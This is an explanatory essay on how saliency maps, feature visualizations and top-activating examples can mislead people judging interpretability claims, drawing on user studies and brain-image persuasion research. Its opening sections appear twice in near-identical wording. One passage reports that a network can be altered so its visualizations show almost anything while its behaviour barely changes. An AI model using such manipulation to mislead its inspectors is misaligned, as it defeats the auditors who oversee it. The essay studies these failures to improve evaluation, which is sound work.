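# How to keep persuasive explanation images from biasing the evaluation of interpretability claims

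## Explanation images and why a convincing one may be wrong

An explanation image is a picture meant to show what a neural network, or a part of it, responds to or relies on. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody can read those weights directly, so researchers in interpretability (the study of what networks have learned and how they reach their outputs) often use pictures. For example, a researcher gives a photograph of a cat to a network that names the object in a photograph, and a program colors the photograph according to how much each part supposedly mattered to the answer "cat". The color is strongest over the ears, so the researcher concludes that the network recognizes cats by their ears.

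*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses this example to show how strongly such a picture appeals to intuition. The conclusion may well be true, but the picture could look just as convincing if it were false. This makes it hard for the evaluator (the researcher, a reviewer, an auditor, a study participant or another AI model) to judge the claim from the picture.

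### How the images are made

The cat picture is a saliency map, a heatmap over an input that marks the parts that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides the methods into two families. Perturbation methods alter parts of the photograph, for instance by covering a patch with gray, and record how far the score for "cat" falls. Gradient methods instead calculate, for each pixel, how much the score would change if the pixel's value changed very slightly. If $S_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ on image $x$, the simplest of them takes the derivative $w = \partial S_c / \partial x$ at the photograph $x_0$, which amounts to treating the network near $x_0$ as linear:

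$$S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b$$

Pixels with large entries in $w$ get strong color. The approximation holds only for tiny changes to that one photograph, so a gradient map gives little idea of how the score would change if the ears were removed.

A popular variant, Grad-CAM, stops the calculation at a late layer of the network, where each channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places) has a coarse map of where its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights each map by the channel's average gradient for the cat score, adds the maps up, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the photograph. The methods sometimes disagree, and nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. In one of the chapter's examples, a standard network gives a photograph of a dog behind a book the label "greyhound" with 35% probability. Two gradient methods mark the dog and some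 of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the book.

A saliency map concerns a single input, whereas a feature visualization supports a general claim about a unit, such as "this unit detects dog heads". A unit is whatever part of the network the researcher wants to explain, such as a neuron, a channel, or a direction found by a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that breaks a network's activity into many components, few of them active at once). *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognizable. Researchers therefore add constraints, which account for some of what makes the final image look convincing.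 They penalize fine-grained noise, require that the image still work after small shifts and rotations, or confine the search to images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. The last option gives the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the second one.

Top-activating images support the same sort of claim with a simpler method. The researcher runs a dataset through the network and keeps the few images that activate the unit most. Researchers still use all these kinds of images, often together. For example, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows the top five images for each sparse-autoencoder unit with a saliency map laid over them.

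Combining optimized images with dataset examples can catch mistakes. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimized image for one unit had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimized several images at once and pushed them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised the guess to fur texture. Images from the dataset broadly agreed, including one of a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur. But top-activating examples can mislead too, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) showed for text. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the language model BERT suggested that it responded to song titles. In another, of 58,645 sentences drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. For many neurons, each dataset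 gave a clear and consistent pattern, so someone who had looked at only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes; some papers call it correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers repeatedly treated the two as the same, and that an explanation can have either without the other.

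Suppose the heatmap program mostly traces edges. A cat's ears have sharp outlines, so the map highlights them regardless of what the network is doing, which makes the map plausible but unfaithful. Leavitt and Morcos point out that gradient methods naturally emphasize edges, which also catch the human eye. Tests on networks with randomized weights confirmed this concern for several methods.

Now suppose the network relies on fur. A faithful map would highlight the cat's flank rather than its ears, and an evaluator might well decide that the method had failed. Networks like this may exist. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability. They made 1,280 such images. Among answers that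 matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose shape 95.9% of the time.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the conflicting images had texture across the background as well as on the object, and that the texture itself contained bits of shape. They instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. (People kept 76%.) On this account, an ear is the sort of feature such a network might use, so the researcher's conclusion could be correct. But specialists running controlled experiments disagree about which cues a well-known network relies on, so an evaluator is unlikely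 to settle the question by looking at a heatmap.

Evaluators tend to compare the map with what they would have looked at themselves. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call this confirmation bias. They use the term more narrowly than psychologists do, to mean judging an explanation by what people think the proper explanation would be, without investigating what the network used. They find it in well-known papers. The paper that introduced integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method, noted with approval that in a translation the German "und" was mostly attributed to "and". A person would expect that attribution, but this doesn't show what the network did. An odd-looking map is also inconclusive, because the method may have failed or may have correctly exposed a network that relies on something odd, and the evaluator can't tell which just by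 looking at the map.

Some numerical scores have the same bias built in. The Pointing Game counts how often the hottest pixel of a map falls on the object. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tried it on a classifier of handwritten digits simple enough that anyone can read off each pixel's contribution. They then changed the weights so that the top-left corner pixel contributed most to every digit's score. Every score rose by the same amount, so the classifier's answers and its 79.51% accuracy stayed the same, but the Pointing Game score of the exact explanation fell from 100% to 0%. The Pointing Game takes no account of how the classifier works, so an edge detector can score well on it. I think this bias is a problem even if a good map should leave out the corner pixel, which plays no part in choosing between digits because it raises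 all scores equally.

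## Explanation images and why a convincing one may be wrong

An explanation image is a picture meant to show what a neural network, or a part of it, responds to or relies on. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody can read those weights directly, so researchers in interpretability (the study of what networks have learned and how they reach their outputs) often turn to pictures. For example, a researcher might give a photograph of a cat to a network that names the object in a photograph. A program then colors the photograph according to how much each part supposedly mattered to the answer "cat". The color is strongest over the ears, so the researcher concludes that the network recognizes cats by their ears.

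*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses this example to show how strongly such a picture appeals to intuition. The conclusion may well be true, but the picture could look just as good if it were false. This makes the claim harder to judge for the evaluator, who may be the researcher, a reviewer, an auditor, a study participant or another AI model.

### How researchers make the images

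The cat picture is a saliency map, a heatmap over an input that marks the parts that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides the methods into two families. Perturbation methods alter parts of the photograph, for instance by covering a patch with gray, and record how far the score for "cat" falls. Gradient methods instead calculate, for each pixel, how much the score would change if the pixel's value changed very slightly. If $S_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ on image $x$, the simplest of them takes the derivative $w = \partial S_c / \partial x$ at the photograph $x_0$, which amounts to treating the network near $x_0$ as linear:

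$$S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b$$

Pixels with large entries in $w$ get strong color. The approximation holds only for tiny changes to that one photograph, so a gradient map gives little idea of how the score would change if the ears were removed.

A popular variant, Grad-CAM, stops the calculation at a late layer of the network, where each channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places) has a coarse map of where its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights each map by the channel's average gradient for the cat score, adds the maps up, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the photograph. The methods sometimes disagree, and nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. In one of the chapter's examples, a standard network labels a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound", with 35% probability. Two gradient methods mark the dog and some of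 the area around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the book.

A saliency map concerns a single input, while a feature visualization is used to support a general claim, such as "this unit detects dog heads". A feature visualization is a synthetic image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The unit can be any part of the network the researcher wants to explain, such as a neuron, a channel, or a direction found by a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that breaks a network's activity into many components, few of them active at once). *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure. The researcher starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes how to change each pixel to increase the unit's activation and makes those changes.

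Without constraints, this search produces fine-grained patterns that excite the unit strongly but look like nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore penalize fine-grained noise, require that the image still excite the unit after small shifts and rotations, or confine the search to images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. The last option gives the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the second one. Some of what makes a feature visualization look convincing comes from the constraints the researcher added.

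Top-activating images support the same sort of claim with a simpler method. The researcher runs a dataset through the network and keeps the few images that activate the unit most. These techniques are still used, often together. For example, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows the top five images for sparse-autoencoder units, with a saliency map laid over each.

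Combining optimized images with dataset examples can catch mistakes. In *Feature Visualization*, an optimized image for one unit showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimized several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur.

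But top-activating examples can mislead too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes a case in text. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the language model BERT suggested that it responded to song titles. In another dataset, of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. For many neurons, each dataset on its own showed a clear and consistent pattern, so someone who had looked at only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

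### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes; some papers call it correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflated the two, and pointed out that an explanation can have either without the other.

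Suppose the heatmap program mostly traces edges. A cat's ears have sharp outlines, so the program highlights them whatever the network is doing, and the resulting map is plausible but unfaithful. Leavitt and Morcos note that gradient methods naturally emphasize edges, which also catch the human eye, and tests on networks with randomized weights confirmed this problem for several methods.

Now suppose the network relies on fur. A faithful map would highlight the cat's flank and not its ears, and an evaluator might well decide that the method had failed. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported networks of roughly this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. When they gave ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, it labelled the picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability. Across 1,280 such conflicting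 images, ResNet-50 chose the texture in 77.9% of the answers that matched either shape or texture, while people chose the shape in 95.9% of theirs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They object that the texture in the conflicting images covered the background as well as the object and carried bits of shape with it, so they suppressed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. If they are right, an ear is the sort of local shape such a network might use, so the researcher's conclusion could be correct. But specialists with controlled experiments disagree about which cues a well-known network relies on,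 so an evaluator is unlikely to settle the question by looking at a heatmap.

People are tempted to judge an explanation by what they think the right one would be, without investigating what the network used. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call this confirmation bias, using the term more narrowly than psychologists do. They find it in well-known papers. For example, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method, noted with approval that in a translation the German "und" was mostly attributed to "and". A person would expect that match, but it doesn't show what the network did. An odd-looking map is no easier to judge by eye, because the method may have failed or may have correctly shown that the network relies on something odd.

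Some numerical scores have the same bias built in. The Pointing Game counts how often the hottest pixel of a map falls on the object. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits simple enough that anyone can read off each pixel's contribution. They then changed the weights so that the top-left corner pixel contributed most to every digit's score. This raised every score by the same amount, so the classifier gave the same answers and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%. Arguably, a good map should leave out a pixel that raises all scores equally, since it plays no part in choosing between digits. Even so, the Pointing Game ignores how the classifier works, and an edge detector could do well on it.

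Jacovi and Goldberg go further and say that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. That seems right about inspection, though people can still judge the result of an experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out. For the cat, one would then ask how closely the map reflects what the network does, and on which photographs. There is no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary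 across tasks and models.

### From a vivid picture to a testable claim

Leavitt and Morcos begin their argument with the bell curve. In one dimension, most of its mass lies near the center, but in high dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell at a distance from the center, like a soap bubble. This is surprising because people naturally assume the mass stays near the center as dimensions are added. Neural networks are also high-dimensional, so untested intuitions about them can go wrong in the same way.

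They argue that interpretability researchers too often fail to check whether the method represents the network and whether the examples shown represent the phenomenon. Pictures make both checks easier to skip. A vivid graphic "can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is faithful, so they advise researchers to be more skeptical the more intuitive a picture feels. No one can inspect every image under every setting of every model, so people look at only some of them, which invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not. Researchers can also read their existing beliefs into an ambiguous picture, as with a Rorschach inkblot.

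Their main remedy is to state claims as falsifiable hypotheses, which they illustrate by rewriting one claim three times. The original is "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network, and a feature-selective neuron responds mainly to one kind of thing). No result could count against this claim, because "foundation" is too vague. The first rewrite predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but shows little about what they do. The second predicts that disabling them will lower the network's accuracy. The third predicts that disabling neurons selective for, say, curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It is paired with a rival hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case disabling the right combination should do more damage than disabling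 single neurons.

"The network recognizes cats by their ears" is a weak claim. A stronger version would include the prediction that covering the ears lowers the cat score more than covering an equal area of the face or flank, along with the result that would count against the claim.

Intuition is still useful. Leavitt and Morcos call it essential for building understanding and, other things being equal, prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one. A heatmap is a good way to get the idea about ears, but that idea still needs to be tested.

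Their position paper argues from case studies and does not measure how much pictures sway people. Its complaint about hypotheses still applies, though. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer methods, which intervene on a network's internal parts, produce more falsifiable claims than heatmaps did, but that many still fall short. An intervention may change several behaviors at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Sometimes quite different internal features appear to explain the same behavior.

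### Three sources of error

The researcher with the cat could be wrong because of the picture itself, what the evaluator already knows or hopes, or the choice of pictures for the figure.

The first problem lies in the method, as with the edge-tracing heatmap, and feature visualizations have a version of it too. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made a visualization for each class in an ordinary image classifier and fed these images back into the network. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activity produced by a class's visualization resembled the activity produced by real photographs of that class about as little as the activity produced by photographs of unrelated things did. The check covered only final-layer units in one network, so it doesn't show that every feature visualization is misleading, but it supports their advice to use such images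 for exploring rather than confirming. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show almost anything while its behavior on real photographs barely changes.

An evaluator can misread an explanation image even when it is faithful. Someone who has read the label "ear detector" under a blurry image is likely to see ears in it, and a researcher whose paper depends on finding ears has a further reason to see them. This is contextual bias, in which a judgment is changed by information that should not affect it.

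Selection can mislead even if every picture is faithful and the evaluator has no expectations. Suppose a method marks the ears in 30 of 200 cat photographs, and the researcher picks four of those 30 for a figure. Readers see ears marked every time, but four photographs drawn at random would all have marked ears only about once in 2,400 draws. Published figures are often selections, and honest researchers say so. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), on units in an image generator, labels its pictures of a "human figure" unit as selected, and reports that at one of the three stages of generation where the unit was most active, the method produced only plain images. Readers therefore know about the failure, but they still cannot tell how typical the chosen pictures are.

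A safeguard against one of these errors may not prevent the others. Even if the photographs are chosen at random, the explanation method may still just trace their edges. Evaluators who already know the hoped-for answer may also be biased toward it, even when the method is well tested.

Forensic science has faced much the same problem. Fingerprint examiners also compare patterns by eye, often never learn for certain whether their conclusions were right, and may know that the suspect has confessed. Because a mistake can send someone to prison, researchers have tested how such knowledge affects examiners, and some laboratories now control what examiners see and when. Evaluators of explanation images could do the same.

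## How far explanation images sway the people who judge them

Controlling what evaluators see takes time and money, so it matters how often explanation images mislead people. Most of the evidence comes from paid participants on online platforms. It concerns two mistakes: believing a network's wrong answer, and believing that one understands a network when one doesn't.

### Believing wrong predictions

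In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one version, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of an image classifier's answer, and said how confident they were that the answer was right. The researchers didn't name the answer, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about, say, sparrows.

They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to explain their own answers. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of a photograph and can show it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from their training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges the matches as a decision tree.

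| Photographs and method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Everyday images, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Everyday images, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions in every row, about 60% on average. They believed the right ones somewhat more often, but the gap was never more than 20 percentage points, and for BagNet on everyday images it was under 2. If someone used the Grad-CAM maps of birds to judge an equal mix of right and wrong predictions and kept the ones they believed, about 52% of those would be right, barely more than the 50% they would get by keeping everything.

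Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their design can't separate the influence of the pictures from a general tendency to say yes. That would require a comparison group who saw no explanations, which the researchers left out because its members, with neither a name nor an explanation, would have had no basis for an answer. The 60% therefore shows that the pictures did little to warn people, but not how much the pictures swayed them.

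A readiness to say yes doesn't help in the other main task, where participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different answer, and had to pick the right answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier had identified the bird correctly, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the classifier had misidentified the bird, the right species was still among the four, but participants' accuracy fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

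The researchers also asked participants which of the four answers the classifier had given. On the misclassified birds, people with Grad-CAM maps got this right 53.6% of the time. So they could learn something from the maps about what the network would answer, but almost nothing about whether it was correct. A map can be faithful to a network that is wrong, so this result is less damaging for interpretability than it first looks. Someone convinced by such a map has misjudged the bird, but not necessarily the network.

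Participants liked having explanation images even though the images rarely helped them catch an error. Before switching to a classifier without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving.

### Heatmaps that look alike but differ in correctness

To test whether explanations mislead people about a network, researchers have to know how wrong each explanation is, and nobody knows that exactly for a real network. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by constructing both the data and the classifier.

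Their 200 participants looked at wiggly curves and predicted whether a supposed AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers had added a bump to each class A curve and a dip to each class B curve, across 30 of its 200 points. The rest of the curve wandered at random and had bumps and dips of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out by eye. A heatmap over the curve was supposed to show where it was. Even a perfect heatmap didn't show whether it was a bump or a dip, so participants still had to look at the curve under the colored part and work out that a bump meant class A and a dip meant class B.

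Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group saw heatmaps centered on the part that mattered. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that part. Color, smoothness and noise stayed the same, so the shifted heatmaps looked just as good. Participants practiced on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. This is forward simulation, a test in which people use explanations to predict outputs they can't see.

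| Heatmap correctness | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was .146 lower at 70% correctness and .165 lower at 55%, and both drops were statistically clear. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues take as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70%. A simpler explanation is that accuracy was already close to .500, the level expected from guessing, and so could not fall much further. If people guessed on all 20 curves, their scores would have a standard deviation of about .11, and the two lowest groups had a similar spread.

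The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The 85% group scored .066 lower, with a 95% confidence interval running from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. The researchers had set a drop of .10, or two extra errors in 20, as the size that would matter. The interval includes both zero and drops larger than .10, so the study doesn't establish that the 85% heatmaps did harm or that they were harmless. The result therefore isn't evidence that a slightly wrong heatmap is good enough. Scores in these two groups varied so much that about 50 people in each were too few to settle the question.

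The averages don't show how unevenly participants scored. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least .8, while many of the rest stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above .75. Worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who caught on at all.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Only 37 of the 200 named the bumps and dips. Another 126 named something else, such as the overall trend or the position of the highlighted area, and 37 reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. Low heatmap correctness explains some of these failures, but only 14 of the 51 people shown perfect heatmaps named the right pattern. Of the 23 in that group who predicted well, 12 named it, nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none.

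Some of this may be because squiggles are hard to describe in words. The two people who coded the answers initially disagreed about 27 of them. Still, a person can apparently use a picture well enough to predict the outputs and yet write the wrong description. That is worrying for interpretability, where the product is usually a sentence like "this unit detects dog heads".

Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 100% group, which saw fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, even though their accuracy was close to chance. Five ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43 in the 100% group, but the correlations were mostly near zero in the other groups.

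This is partly because ratings can't track accuracy in a group where nearly everyone is guessing. That doesn't explain the 85% group, where some people did well and others didn't, but most of the ratings were still unrelated to accuracy. Even in the 100% group, the link came mainly from people who scored at least .8. Perhaps people who found the rule knew they had, because it kept working during practice, while the others could judge only by how the heatmap looked. The experiment can't confirm this. With about 50 people per group, each correlation is uncertain by roughly .25 in either direction, so the difference between groups is suggestive at best.

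The study's controlled design makes it valuable but also limits it. It used no real network, the rule was simpler than most of what networks learn, and the heatmaps were wrong in only one way. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none.

### Faithfulness scores and human understanding

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used real networks and included people who saw no explanation. They recruited 1,150 participants for three tasks and tested six kinds of saliency map. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching anyone how the network works. The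 researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps, and Grad-CAM's overall score was 1.34. The second task used two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart, and the best methods scored 1.13. In the third, a standard network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped, with scores between 0.90 and 1.00.

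Faithfulness didn't explain the difference in usefulness. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with Deletion, a common test that removes the pixels a map marks as most important and records how far the network's score falls. Maps that scored better were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. Some of the least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks were among the most faithful by this measure.

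A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. If a map shows that the network used the background, anyone can see that the background is snow. But if the map highlights the ears of two nearly identical foxes, the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears mattered.

The weak link between faithfulness and usefulness could mean that faithful maps often don't help people, or that Deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, since its results depend on how the pixels are removed. Colin and colleagues also tested only six methods on three tasks, and the methods differed in how tidy and complicated their maps looked. When Baer and colleagues held appearance constant, a large loss of correctness clearly did matter. Faithfulness can therefore matter to understanding, but an evaluator can't safely infer from a higher score on a standard faithfulness test that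 people will understand the network better.

One group of participants saw maps computed from the photograph without using the network. Colin and colleagues conclude from this group's results that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The group's scores were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so the differences from having no explanation were small, and one score was better. I would treat the conclusion as a possibility that still needs a proper test.

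### Incorrect explanations and reliance

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani built a system that made bail decisions using prohibited information such as race or gender. Participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system when it came with a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same. Only 41 people took part, so the ratio could easily have been much smaller or larger. The explanation concerned criminal records, not images. The researchers also designed it to mislead, so the result is more relevant to an auditor checking a company's claims than to a researcher checking their own.

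People don't trust every explanation, though. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that meaningless explanations made it harder for 60 participants to judge how well a system performed. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which nonsensical explanations lowered trust, but also others in which incorrect ones raised it. I suspect the effect depends on whether the explanation looks wrong. If so, evaluators could still be misled by heatmaps that are wrong but look plausible.

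Visual explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about documents. Participants reliably told correct answers from incorrect ones using the visual explanations, and could often work out the correct answer from the explanations alone. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, though they may not do so in practice.

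The results probably differ from those of the bird studies because viewers can read the document. If the system answers a question about an invoice total but highlights the delivery date, anyone can see that something is wrong. A layperson has no similar way to check a highlighted patch of feathers. Heatmaps that support claims about a network's inner workings are usually closer to the bird images in this respect.

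Written explanations seem to have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation of how the AI had reached it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and a wrong picture combined with a wrong text doubly misled people. When the picture and the text disagreed, people were more likely to question the AI. This suggests that a simple precaution is to have someone who hasn't seen the picture write the interpretation, then check whether the two agree.

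### Whether pictures persuade simply by being there

A stronger claim is that a scientific-looking picture makes people believe whatever text it accompanies, even if it adds no information. Much of the support came from studies that used brain scans. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies, each with a bad argument. One article concluded that watching television improves math skills because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Every student read one article with a brain scan, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. They rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each article made sense, and the articles with brain scans got the highest ratings.

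A second experiment, with 128 students, tested whether the effect was due only to the visual complexity of brain scans. Scans did better than equally colorful maps of brain activity that looked less like a brain, but the reported result (t = 1.85) passes the usual significance threshold only in a one-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans. Those who saw a scan next to the article agreed more strongly that brain imaging could work as a lie detector. The effects in the three experiments were .26, .20 and .40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel called small to medium.

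Other researchers later gave these results much more weight than McCabe and Castel had. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the effect but had trouble finding it. They repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people in total. Only one of the ten repeats, with 68 members of the public, gave a significant result. When they pooled these results with the original data, the brain scan raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

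Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, also expected to find an effect. They ran three experiments with 988 people and found no sign that brain scans made research seem more credible than photographs or bar charts. In the first experiment, people found articles with scans more interesting (78 points out of 100, against about 70), but this difference disappeared in the two larger experiments. All participants saw a picture of some sort, so the study tests whether brain scans persuade more than other pictures, not whether pictures in general persuade.

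*Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments in which 1,476 mock jurors read summaries of criminal cases. Brain images had no effect on verdicts, recommended sentences or judgments of blame beyond that of verbal expert testimony about the brain.

The effect of irrelevant neuroscience text has replicated better than the effect of brain images. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* summarizes a well-known experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying but had no effect on good ones. Michael and colleagues repeated the part with bad explanations five times. Across the original and these replications, the added neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.57. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure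 of neuroscience explanations*, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that adding a brain image to an explanation that already contained irrelevant neuroscience had no further effect. If explanation images work the same way, a label such as "ear detector" may deserve at least as much suspicion as the image it accompanies.

But they may not work the same way. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an effect called truthiness, which researchers have replicated several times. People are more likely to believe a trivia claim when a related photograph appears beside it, even though the photograph is no evidence for the claim. For example, a photograph of macadamia nuts makes people more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches.

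Michael and colleagues suggest why a brain scan might not persuade people. A picture that connects with what people already know makes an idea easier to grasp, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. A brain scan means little to someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are. A picture of a cat with highlighted ears is more like the picture of macadamia nuts, because everyone recognizes a cat. If they are right, explanation images could persuade people where brain scans failed, and a feature visualization might persuade an expert more than a layperson, because the expert has more to connect it with. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

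### Laypeople and interpretability researchers

There is fairly good evidence that explanation images often fail to help lay participants notice a wrong prediction, and that lay participants who feel they understand a network may be doing little better than guessing about it. There is much less reason to think that an image will persuade people regardless of what it shows.

The participants in these studies differed from the people who usually evaluate interpretability claims. HIVE's participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard about it and knowing the basics. Colin and colleagues didn't take expertise into account, and they note that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 66 of the 200 participants said they had a technical background, but that could cover many kinds of experience.

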